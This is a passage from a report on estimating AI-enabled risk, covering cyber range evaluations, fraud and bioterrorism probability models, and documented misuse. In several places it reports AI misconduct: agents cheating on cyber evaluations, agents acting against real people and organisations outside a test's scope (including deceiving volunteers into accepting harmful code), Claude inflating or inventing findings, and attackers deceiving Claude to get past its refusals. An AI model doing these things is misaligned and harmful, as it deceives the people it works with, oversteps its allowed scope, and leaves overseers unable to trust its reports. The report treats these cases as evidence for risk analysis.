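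The fourth stage is to run the tests and work out what they imply about costs. The model tested was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its scores are now only of historical interest. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often made small errors in its commands or kept trying variations of a generic approach.

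Its success rate was 40% at avoiding detection and related skills, 30% at developing malware, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. These rates would correspond to 11 successes in total if the four groups contained 15, 10, 9 and 16 challenges respectively. In that case, the two lowest rates each reflect one success, which is too few to tell which of those skills was weaker.

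Rodriguez and colleagues then turned the results into advice for defenders. The model did best at avoiding detection, which matters most during installation and command and control. They concluded that evaluators had paid too much attention to exploitation and too little to how AI might help an intruder stay hidden. Defenders could respond by monitoring systems inside the network more closely. Security teams could also use the results to imitate AI-assisted attackers more realistically in exercises, or to compare defences by how much each one adds to the effort and expense of an attack.

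Evaluation results are a weaker basis for setting priorities than the framework suggests. It calls for measures of time and cost, but the main published results are success rates, which don't show how much an attacker would save. The ranking of skills also went out of date quickly. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It reports that the most capable models reached the most serious outcome on an average of 20 out of 41 tasks in a public test of exploit development. These tasks aren't comparable with the earlier ones, so the results don't show how fast models improved. But a defender who had treated exploitation as the phase where AI helped least would have had to reconsider within a year and a half.

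### Separate tests and a 32-step attack

AISI tests models on single skills and on whole attacks, and the results can differ widely. Its single-skill tests include 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

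The same two models usually failed when they had to complete a whole attack. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. In the first published tests, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2.

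Later results were better, as AISI reported in May 2026 and UK AISI and CAISI reported that summer.

| Model | When reported | Attempts finished | Average steps reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5, retested | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
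| Kimi K3 | August 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Leading US models | August 2026 | Up to 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

The average number of steps can misrepresent a typical attempt. Mythos Preview's first version averaged 22 steps, but three of its ten attempts reached step 32, so the other seven averaged about 18. An analyst who saw only the average might think the model usually got two-thirds of the way.

A complete record of the steps doesn't explain why a model stopped. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) points out that a model may lack the skill for a particular step or may be unable to sustain a long plan. Evaluators could distinguish these by starting a fresh attempt just before the difficult step. If the model then completes that step easily, the length of the task is the more likely problem. Because the cause of a failure can be unclear, single-skill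 tests are worth keeping even though a cyber range is closer to a real attack.

The Last Ones also covers only part of the kill chain, despite having 32 steps. It starts after the attacker has gained access to the network, so it gives no evidence about delivery. AISI planted a route through the network, so an attack is always possible. There are no active defenders or defensive tools, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

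The models' safeguards also differ from those most users encounter. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure what the models could do. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an *open-weight* model, which anybody can download, run and modify. Attackers can often remove the safeguards from such models, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attack.

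AISI estimated that the best open-weight models it tested in mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. So a test of a closed model with its safeguards off may show what attackers will be able to do some months later using open-weight models without safeguards. But AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

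### A network with stronger defences

AISI then built a harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, including automated protection on individual machines, and no planted route for the attacker. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

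Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. Twelve successes in 12 runs still leave some doubt about reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would get that result about one time in twenty. A larger doubt is whether the models would do as well against a different network. All the runs attacked the same one, so repeating them doesn't answer that question.

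Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many differences between Zero Energy and a real company. The network was small and entirely on-premises, whereas most organisations use cloud services. It had no real users and no old, forgotten systems. AISI had switched off one standard protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. The automated protection was running, but no person or AI system was responding to alerts.

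A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had planned, though they had no login details. The next version will test attacks from outside and inside the network separately. That would let an analyst place the results for getting in and for moving around afterwards on different links.

Some of these omissions may make the test harder than a real attack. An attacker might do better with a larger budget or with a person guiding the model. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' capabilities. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the simulated network may also be more secure than many real ones.

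But Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) quotes him as saying that the tests don't show whether a model could evade "a capable security operations team". His advice covers several phases. Organisations should take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, fix vulnerabilities within hours, watch continuously for suspicious activity, and be able to isolate and restore compromised systems. Monitoring and the ability to isolate and restore systems would be useful even if a model could always find a way in.

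An evaluator also needs to check how a model reached the goal. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal through a shortcut in the test may not have the skill the test is meant to measure. Cheating is harder to distinguish from a legitimate solution on a range without a planted route, because finding an unexpected route is part of the task.

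### The argument that capability tests don't measure risk

Even a perfect cyber range would not measure whether anyone wants to use the model for an attack. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that evaluators have neglected this question. They divide risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating its consequences. A capability test identifies a hazard and helps estimate its frequency, but gives little information about its consequences.

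To judge frequency, Lukošiūtė and Swanda want evaluators to ask why attackers would adopt a tool. Attackers might adopt it because it cuts costs, allows more attacks at once, requires less expertise or helps them evade defences. To judge consequences, they want evaluators to ask who would adopt the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it lets many more people become attackers.

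Lukošiūtė and Swanda support the argument with figures on phishing, from which they infer that writing emails probably wasn't what limited the number of attacks. ChatGPT made fluent writing widely available in November 2022, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. The APWG recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses.

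The inference is reasonable but covers only the number of attacks. If AI helped criminals send the same number of better-targeted emails, the totals could stay flat while losses rose. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the tools.

They raise a further doubt about tests of persuasive writing, which can measure the wrong skill for a given scenario. Some scammers may deliberately write unconvincing emails so that only the most gullible people reply, and a model that writes more convincing emails could be less useful to them. This wouldn't apply to the impersonation fraud, where the fraudster has chosen one customer and needs her to believe him.

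In their own case study, Lukošiūtė and Swanda asked three models 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot, worded neutrally to avoid revealing any malicious purpose. The models answered at least 90% of these questions, but only 8% to 34% of a set of openly malicious requests from an existing benchmark. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered just over half of the neutral questions correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered a third correctly.

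Despite these results, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate. The chatbots saved attackers some time without letting them attack many more targets, and a complete novice still couldn't carry out an attack. They based the rating on judgement rather than calculation, and it could change quickly. Developments that would concern them include openly available tools that automate an attacker's work after a break-in.

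By 2026, much of the basis for the moderate rating no longer held. Successful runs on Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168, and nobody had to direct the model. An open-weight model had completed The Last Ones, which mostly involves work after a break-in. Costs, scale and the expertise required had therefore all moved in the attackers' favour, at least in tests. There was still much less evidence on evading defences, because the ranges had no security teams.

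These results do not refute the general argument about risk. Neither range measures how many attackers will adopt the models or how much damage they will do. Researchers also disagree about how to turn test results into probabilities, and two estimates of attack success differ by a factor of about seven.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend assessing risks before building tests, so that researchers don't spend years on capabilities no attacker will use. They consider the counterargument that broad testing gives early warning, and reply that limited resources still force researchers to choose. The counterargument looks stronger after 2026. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which a model solved on its first use. If AISI had waited for evidence that attackers were using such models, it would have started later.

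### What real attackers have done

Documented misuse can show whether attackers are adopting AI, though not how often they succeed because of it. The 12,000 attempts that Rodriguez and colleagues analysed include examples from every part of the kill chain. Hacking groups asked Gemini to help them research targets, write code, compose persuasive messages and find sensitive documents, among other things. But a request for help doesn't show that the answer was useful, or that the attack went ahead.

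In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected an espionage campaign in September in which attackers used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, including finding weaknesses and sorting through stolen data, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions.

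In February of that year, Lukošiūtė and Swanda had written that attackers were using chatbots for basic tasks rather than trying to create autonomous hacking agents. The campaign suggests that this was out of date within nine months. It also involved the kind of attacker they considered most worrying, one with both skill and serious aims. But the attackers relied mainly on existing hacking tools, so the campaign was new mainly in its speed and autonomy.

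The campaign also supports their doubts about safeguards. The attackers misled Claude about the purpose of the work, much as the questions in the case study were worded neutrally to hide their purpose. Claude's refusals didn't stop the campaign, but Anthropic's monitoring of accounts eventually did. If attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer would have no accounts to monitor.

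The campaign is weaker evidence of uplift. Nobody knows how many of the thirty organisations the same group could have broken into without AI. Claude also sometimes exaggerated its findings or made them up, so the attackers had to check its work. The account comes from the company that makes Claude, which published few technical details that outsiders could verify.

Less is public about more recent cases. The Jakarta Post reports separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, without saying what the AI did. An analyst can count these as signs that attackers are adopting AI but can't yet assign them to a phase.

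| Phase | Evidence from real attackers | Evidence from tests | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Requests to Gemini; the 2025 campaign | Rodriguez and colleagues; The Last Ones | Whether AI helps attackers find better targets |
| Weaponisation | Requests to Gemini; the 2025 campaign | Rodriguez and colleagues; UK AISI and CAISI | Time and money saved |
| Delivery | Requests to Gemini | Rodriguez and colleagues; the ranges start later | How often AI-assisted attempts get through |
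| Exploitation | Requests to Gemini; the 2025 campaign | UK AISI and CAISI; both ranges | Success on networks with security teams |
| Installation | Requests to Gemini; the 2025 campaign | Rodriguez and colleagues | Whether AI helps an intruder stay for months |
| Command and control | Requests to Gemini | Rodriguez and colleagues | Whether a security team would notice |
| Actions on objectives | Requests to Gemini; the 2025 campaign | Both ranges, up to control of the network | Damage done and time to recover |

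Unlike the biological map, the cyberattack map has some evidence from real attackers for every phase, but for delivery and for command and control, that evidence consists only of requests for help. The evidence that a model can take over a whole network without human direction comes only from tests, as does the evidence about hardened networks with no known route in.

### When a test affects real people

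AI agents being tested on cyber ranges can act against real targets, although the ranges seem safer than biological experiments because their targets are simulated. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents had taken actions against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation in July (*Incident Report*, 2026). About two weeks before that incident, OpenAI agents in another evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

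AISI ran the evaluation 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive volunteers into accepting harmful code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

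AISI had given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents used access they already had to pursue their assigned goal, rather than escaping from a closed environment. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led them to believe that they couldn't solve the task within its intended scope, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

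The incident also provided some accidental evidence about a link that the ranges leave out, because the agents met real people who could question what they were doing. Those people stopped the most serious attempts, which shows that a model with strong technical skills can still fail when an attack depends on a person's trust. There were too few attempts to estimate how often defenders would succeed, particularly since most came from one agent's sustained activity.

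AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened its control of internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and reviewed how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its testing. The Zero Energy runs had no internet access, which protected outsiders but meant the models lacked resources that a real attacker would have. An analyst comparing cyber evaluations from before and after the incident should therefore record whether the models had internet access, because a lower score may partly reflect the safer setup.

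## Can the links be multiplied into an estimate of risk?

An analyst who knew the probability of every link could multiply them to find how likely one attempt is to cause the harm:

P(harm) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Here p₁ is the probability that the first link succeeds, and each later p is the probability that its link succeeds given that all the earlier ones have. Multiplying the result by the number of attempts in a year, N, and by the average harm from a success, h, gives the expected harm:

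expected harm = N × P(harm) × h.

The first formula is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. It doesn't assume that the links are independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier links. But few of the evaluations on the maps for fraud, biology and cyberattacks measured such a probability, so an analyst has to estimate most of the inputs by judgement.

### The fraud in numbers

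The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the AI tool improves the fraudster's message or cloned voice (link 2) and makes the customer more likely to believe it (link 4), but changes nothing else.

| Link | Without AI | With AI | Largest possible gain from the no-AI figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Target and details | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 times |
| 2. Message or voice | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 times |
| 3. Contact reaches her | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 times |
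| 4. She believes it | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 times |
| 5. She sends the money | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 6. Bank neither stops nor recovers it | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 times |
| All six | 0.0095 | 0.034 | |

About one attempt in 106 succeeds without AI, compared with about one in 29 with it, a 3.6-fold increase. If the tool also lets fraudsters make 10,000 attempts a year instead of 1,000, expected successes rise from about 9 to 340, a 36-fold increase. At £3,000 per success, the expected annual loss rises from about £28,000 to just over £1 million. In this example, the increase in attempts adds more to the risk than the improvement in the calls, and a test of voice quality would not measure that increase.

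The last column shows how much the overall risk estimate would rise if a link became certain. Making link 1 certain raises the estimate by at most 11%, however good the AI tool is at research, because fraudsters already succeed at that step nine times in ten. Link 4 is the bottleneck, so making it certain would raise the estimate by far the most.

For defenders, the starting probability matters less, because halving any link halves the total. To cancel the 3.6-fold increase on its own, the bank would have to cut link 6 from 0.7 to about 0.19. To also cancel the increase in attempts, it would have to cut the link to about 0.02, by stopping or recovering 98% of the payments.

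### Where multiplication misleads

The formula requires the probability of each link given the earlier ones, but analysts often have only an average for each link. Suppose half of all fraudsters are skilled and succeed at each of two links with probability 0.9, while the other half are unskilled and succeed with probability 0.1. The average at each link is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25. The correct figure is

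½ × 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

The first link removes most of the unskilled fraudsters. Nine in ten of those who pass it are skilled, so the group's average chance of passing the second link is 0.82, not 0.5. With six such links, multiplying the averages gives 0.016, while the correct figure is 0.27, about 17 times higher.

An analyst's uncertainty about an AI model has the same effect. If a new AI model is equally likely to be good at both links or bad at both, the analyst should again use 0.41. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for evading detection. According to the paper, analysts avoid modelling these connections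 because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten pairs with five inputs to 45 with ten inputs.

Dependence between links can also make the product too high. Many of the customers who most readily believe a caller may have children who already watch their bank accounts. If so, customers who believe the call are less likely to pay than customers in general would be, and a survey of all customers would overestimate link 5.

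Retries complicate the estimate further. If a customer has a 10% chance of believing each call, and the calls are independent, the chance that she believes at least one of three is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. But if one customer in ten would believe any such call and the others never would, the chance is still 10% after three calls. It could also be above 27% if the fraudster learns from each refusal. An analyst therefore needs evidence about repeated calls to the same people, which a test with one call per volunteer can't provide.

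Alternative routes also raise the overall probability of success. If a fraudster tries two independent routes with success probabilities a and b, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies this to biological attacks, where an attacker may have several ways to acquire material. An analyst who bases the probability for that stage on only one route will underestimate the attacker's chances.

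When routes share a link, treating them as independent overestimates the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose a fraudster can phone a bank customer or write to her, and each approach has a 50% chance of getting her to attempt a payment. There is also a 50% chance that her bank holds payments, which would block both routes. Each route then succeeds 25% of the time, and treating them as independent gives 44%. The analyst should instead combine the two approaches first, which gives 75%, and then multiply by the 50% chance that the bank doesn't hold payments, which gives 37.5%.

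Even the number of links can affect the estimate. An analyst might give link 5 a probability of 0.5. If a colleague splits it into four smaller links and cautiously gives each 0.7, the product is 0.24, which roughly halves the estimated risk even though the fraud is the same.

### A six-step method for producing the numbers

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to estimate the inputs and carry the uncertainty through to the result. They work mainly at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, and developed the method on cyberattacks. It has six steps:

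1. Choose scenarios by combining types of actor, target and attack. The cyber lists they used allow 560 combinations, so they kept those that history or plausibility supports, along with a few novel ones.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that each step succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate every factor without AI, using historical rates and incident reports where possible.
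4. Choose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as indicators of how much AI might change each factor.
5. Ask experts to translate benchmark results into new values for the factors.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

The fifth step turns test results into a probability for a link. Researchers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five of them. For each task, they ask experts a question such as how likely a criminal group would be to develop a piece of malware if that task were the hardest its AI model could reliably solve. The answers form a curve that relates test performance to probability. When a new model comes out, researchers can read its effect on the probability from the curve without consulting the experts again.

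The experts first answer alone, then discuss and revise their answers. For each factor they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. One scenario can take a month of part-time work. To save effort, Murray and colleagues don't ask about uplift for steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time. AI could raise the success rate of these steps by at most 18%, just as it could raise that of link 1 of the fraud by at most 11%.

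This procedure makes the inference from a benchmark to a link explicit, but doesn't test it. If experts wrongly believe that success in hacking exercises carries over to real networks, the curve will include the same mistake. Jackson and colleagues describe expert judgement partly as a way to compensate for weak evaluations, and argue for improving the evaluations too.

Murray and colleagues did one small check on the estimates without AI. Before sending a scenario to an expert, they secretly changed three of its twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that a careful reviewer can catch clearly wrong figures, but one reviewer's agreement with the other nine probabilities doesn't show that they were accurate.

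They also tried using a language model to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its estimates followed a similar pattern to those of one of two human groups. Simulated experts are much cheaper, but Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity, because the tool making the estimates is the same kind of system as the one being assessed, and the two could share a blind spot.

In the sixth step, researchers turn each expert's range into a probability distribution. They use a beta distribution for probabilities, because it stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attempts, they use a PERT distribution, whose average is

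(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

If an expert thinks fraudsters will make at least 500 attempts, most likely 1,000 and at most 4,000, the expected number is about 1,417. An analyst who used only the best guess of 1,000 would underestimate the expected number by nearly a third.

A computer then draws one value for each factor, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. This *Monte Carlo simulation* gives a range of results instead of a single total. In the fraud example, if link 4 could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.3 and the other no-AI figures were certain, the probability of success would range from about 0.003 to 0.028. Murray and colleagues take all the values in each draw from the same expert. This preserves some of the dependence between factors, because an expert who thinks AI is very useful will tend to give high values throughout.

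The method leaves out some dependencies, such as the one between the number of actors and the probability of success. Criminals who hear that a fraud works will try it more often. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that their ranges express uncertainty about average harm, not the full variation in harm. The method will probably underestimate the risk when a few extreme events cause most of the damage, so they recommend modelling those events separately.

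### A model of bioterrorism

Analysts have far less data on biological attacks than on cybercrime. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) nevertheless estimates the chance that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance. The estimate assumes no further safeguards and excludes attacks by states or with agents such as anthrax.

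The model compares the situation without AI help with one in which future AI systems pass two tests. The first is a randomised trial in which AI raises by ten percentage points the share of people with science or engineering degrees who can make a virus as complex as influenza. The second is a study in which AI helps people produce attack plans that an expert panel considers satisfactory.

| Input | Without AI help | If AI passes both tests |
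|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 people | Same |
| People with science or engineering bachelor's degrees | 20 million | Same |
| Others | 200 million | Same |
| Share of each group who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20%, 1% and 0.1% | 40%, 11% and 1% |
| Those who would try in a year, per million capable people | 0.3, 0.03 and 0.01 | 0.3, 0.06 and 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | Same |
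| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | Same |

Another input is the share of would-be attackers who would be caught or stopped. Righetti drew the inputs from past cases of bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

With AI help, the estimated chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and Righetti values the increase at about $100 billion. With 90% confidence, the annual chance is between 0.02% and 1.4% without AI help, and between 0.15% and 13% with it. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their own median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. GovAI's summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives those two percentages as the author's own result, but the gap between the author's and reviewers' estimates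 is small compared with the uncertainty.

The estimated increase in risk may be more reliable than the estimated risk with or without AI. Righetti's estimate rises about sevenfold and the reviewers' about sixfold. The chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, put at 20%, is the same with and without AI help, so an error in that figure would change both totals by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged. But the ratio depends on how many more people could make a virus with AI help and how many of them would try. The number who would try is especially difficult to check, because hardly anyone has ever tried.

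The 1.0% result is also conditional on AI passing the tests, so quoting it as the current risk would be misleading. Hong and colleagues found no sign of a ten-point gain in their laboratory trial, which used mid-2025 models and harmless substitute tasks.

### Two estimates of the same attack

Cyber ranges let analysts compare a product of separate probabilities with the result of a whole attack. Anterola and colleagues did this while looking for common danger thresholds for AI developers, and the two figures differed.

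One estimate of the probability that criminals succeed in an attack that takes over a company's network multiplies the probabilities of eight phases, taken from a profile of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks*. These are 1.00 for reconnaissance, 0.60 for initial access, 0.50 for running malicious code, 0.70 for gaining higher privileges, 0.65 for moving through the network, 0.90 for collecting data, 0.85 for extracting it and 0.80 for making money from the attack. The product is 0.084. But Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network takeover, The Last Ones, in six out of ten attempts, which gives an estimate of 0.60, about seven times higher.

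Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. If the true rate were 0.084, the probability of six or more successes in ten attempts would be less than 1 in 10,000. Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty about the true rate, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.26.

The borrowed figures explain at most part of it. In the ransomware profile, AI helps most with initial access and running malicious code, whereas the hardest phases on the range were moving through the network and extracting data. When Anterola and colleagues varied the probabilities for those two phases, the product stayed between about 0.05 and 0.12.

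They describe the two figures as estimates of the same quantity and leave the disagreement open. But the figures seem to cover different scenarios. The range gives the model its initial access and doesn't require it to make money. Removing those two phases from the product raises it to about 0.17, still well below 0.60. The range also has a planted route and no defenders. These differences could plausibly account for the rest of the gap, but nobody has measured how much each one matters.

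Another possible reason is that "attempt" means different things in the different figures. Elsewhere in the same paper, Anterola and colleagues assume that criminals without AI succeed in half of their 50,000 attempts a year at this kind of attack. A 50% success rate would be strange if the phase product of 0.084 described the same attempts. Counting every probe of a company's defences as an attempt would give a lower success rate than counting only serious intrusions.

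Either definition works if the analyst uses it throughout. In the no-AI version of the fraud, 1,000 attempts that begin with choosing a target lead to 270 customers receiving a convincing call or message. From that point, the chance of success is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.035. Multiplying 270 by 0.035 gives the correct total of about 9 successes, while multiplying 1,000 by 0.035 mixes the definitions and gives 35, almost four times too many.

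An end-to-end result is usually the better starting point if its scenario matches the one under study, because it already reflects how the links depend on each other. An analyst can then multiply it by the probabilities of the links the test left out. For the takeover, that means multiplying 0.60 by the chance of getting in and the chance of avoiding a security team. The analyst can estimate the first from real attacks, but the tests give almost no evidence on the second.

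Anterola and colleagues used 0.60 to estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to global cybercrime damage. Using 0.084 instead would lower this only to about $52 billion, because most of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other common crimes. Both totals are far above the $1 billion they used as a reference point, but that result depends on their assumption that AI increases the number of attacks by 2% to 20%, varying by type. They chose those percentages themselves and describe all such inputs as illustrative.

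### When numbers are worth having

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make a risk assessment easier to correct. Almost any outcome fits a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage, but a prediction of a tenfold increase can be proved wrong. Regulators can also use numbers to set limits. For example, the US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

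Aviation analysts can check their estimates against many flights. Fraud and cybercrime are also common enough to count, but checking estimates against those counts may still be inconclusive. Anterola and colleagues used a baseline of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An increase of $68 billion would be hard to detect against such an uncertain total. Jackson and colleagues add that as attackers come to use AI routinely, researchers will lose the AI-free baseline they need for comparison.

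Anterola and colleagues declined to give an overall risk estimate for biological attacks. Nobody has observed how often sophisticated attacks normally occur, how often a whole chain succeeds, or how much harm a typical success causes. Experts can make their guesses more consistent, but they can't check them against attacks that haven't happened. Righetti faced the same lack of data but published an estimate, partly to show where experts disagree. Showing that disagreement is a better reason to publish the inputs than to rely on the overall estimate.

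Walsh's *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* proposes a formula that multiplies probabilities for six steps in a biological attack, then argues that the framework doesn't give someone managing biological risk enough to act on. Walsh had no data for the probabilities and expected studies of particular scenarios to have trouble keeping up with AI. He accepted that chatbots make it easier to find information already online, which probably raises the chance of success at the planning step. But without knowing by how much, a manager can't judge whether the added risk is acceptable.

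Walsh also pointed out that probability and severity affect each other. A more dangerous organism may be harder to obtain, which lowers the chance of success. If an attack succeeds, a severe disease may prompt a stronger public health response, which reduces the harm. Multiplying separate estimates of probability and severity misses both effects. He therefore suggested holding one of them fixed when making comparisons.

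Walsh's fallback was to rate each step as low, medium or high, and to worry when AI moves a step into a higher category. This avoids false precision but can hide large changes. In the fraud example, AI raises the probability of belief from 0.1 to 0.2, which doubles the number of victims, yet many analysts would call both figures low. Numerical bands, such as those Wisakanto and colleagues use, have the same problem because each covers a wide range of probabilities. Touzet and colleagues point to the UK's National Risk Register, which plots threats on a grid of likelihood and impact. Bands are easier to defend than exact figures, but an analyst should also record any change within a band.

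Greater detail doesn't solve the problem either. Murray and colleagues found that smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But they also warn that experts may imagine different attacks when they estimate each step, so the combined figure may not describe any real attack. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that detailed models give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. They also noted that a model covering only a few scenarios gives a lower bound on total risk, so it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

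These criticisms are more persuasive because Murray is an author of both papers. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions rather than abandoning numbers, and suggest that agreement about which safeguard works best may matter more than agreement about the total. They also argue that the evidence needed depends on the decision. A rough estimate may be enough to rank safeguards, but setting a safety limit calls for cautious, high-end estimates.

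Anterola and colleagues take a similar approach in their own proposal. Their lowest cyber threshold doesn't depend on the $68 billion estimate. It would require stronger safeguards once a model completes the whole range at a rate distinguishable from zero, with the computing budget and number of trials fixed in advance. Under the statistical test they chose, a single success is enough. Outsiders can easily verify the test, but it doesn't measure how much harm the model would cause.

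Suppose two analysts of the fraud agree on everything except link 4, which one puts at 0.05 and the other at 0.2. Their totals differ by a factor of four, but both find that a bank hold which halves link 6 would prevent half the losses. To judge whether a hold costing £100,000 a year is worthwhile, however, they would need to know the total. The hold would save about £14,000 a year on the original no-AI figures and about £510,000 on the figures with AI and 10,000 attempts. Most of that difference comes from the number of attempts, so the bank would learn more from estimating how many of its customers receive such calls than from testing cloned voices again.

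## Does the method work for harms that nobody intends?

Most of the chains so far begin with somebody who wants to cause harm, such as a fraudster or a hacking group. But AI systems can also cause harm that nobody intends. A hiring tool may mark down good applicants because of their sex, or a user may come to believe something false and frightening after weeks of talking to a chatbot. An analyst can draw a chain for some of these harms, but the chain can't start with a person's decision to attack. Other harms build up so gradually that it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins.

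Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, separates three pathways to harm. In misuse, a person or an AI agent uses a system for a purpose it wasn't meant for. In failure-mediated harm, the system does something wrong and the controls around it don't contain the failure. The expected loss from one use is then

P(failure) × P(harm, given the failure) × average severity.

In the third pathway, the system meets every requirement and still causes harm. The expected loss is the probability of the harmful behaviour multiplied by its average severity, because there is no failure to estimate. Srivastava hasn't tested the method on real systems, but the third pathway matters for any evidence map because evaluators who only check a system against its requirements won't find a harm that the requirements allow.

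### A hiring tool that discriminates

Matsumoto and Ema designed their Risk Chain Model in 2020 for companies that provide AI services. In Japan, the company that runs a service often gets its data from one supplier and its model from another, so no single company controls all the causes of a harm. They borrowed part of their solution from Japanese accounting rules. A company guards against fictitious sales with four checks, starting with the customer's credit when an order arrives and ending with the unpaid balance, because no single check is reliable enough.

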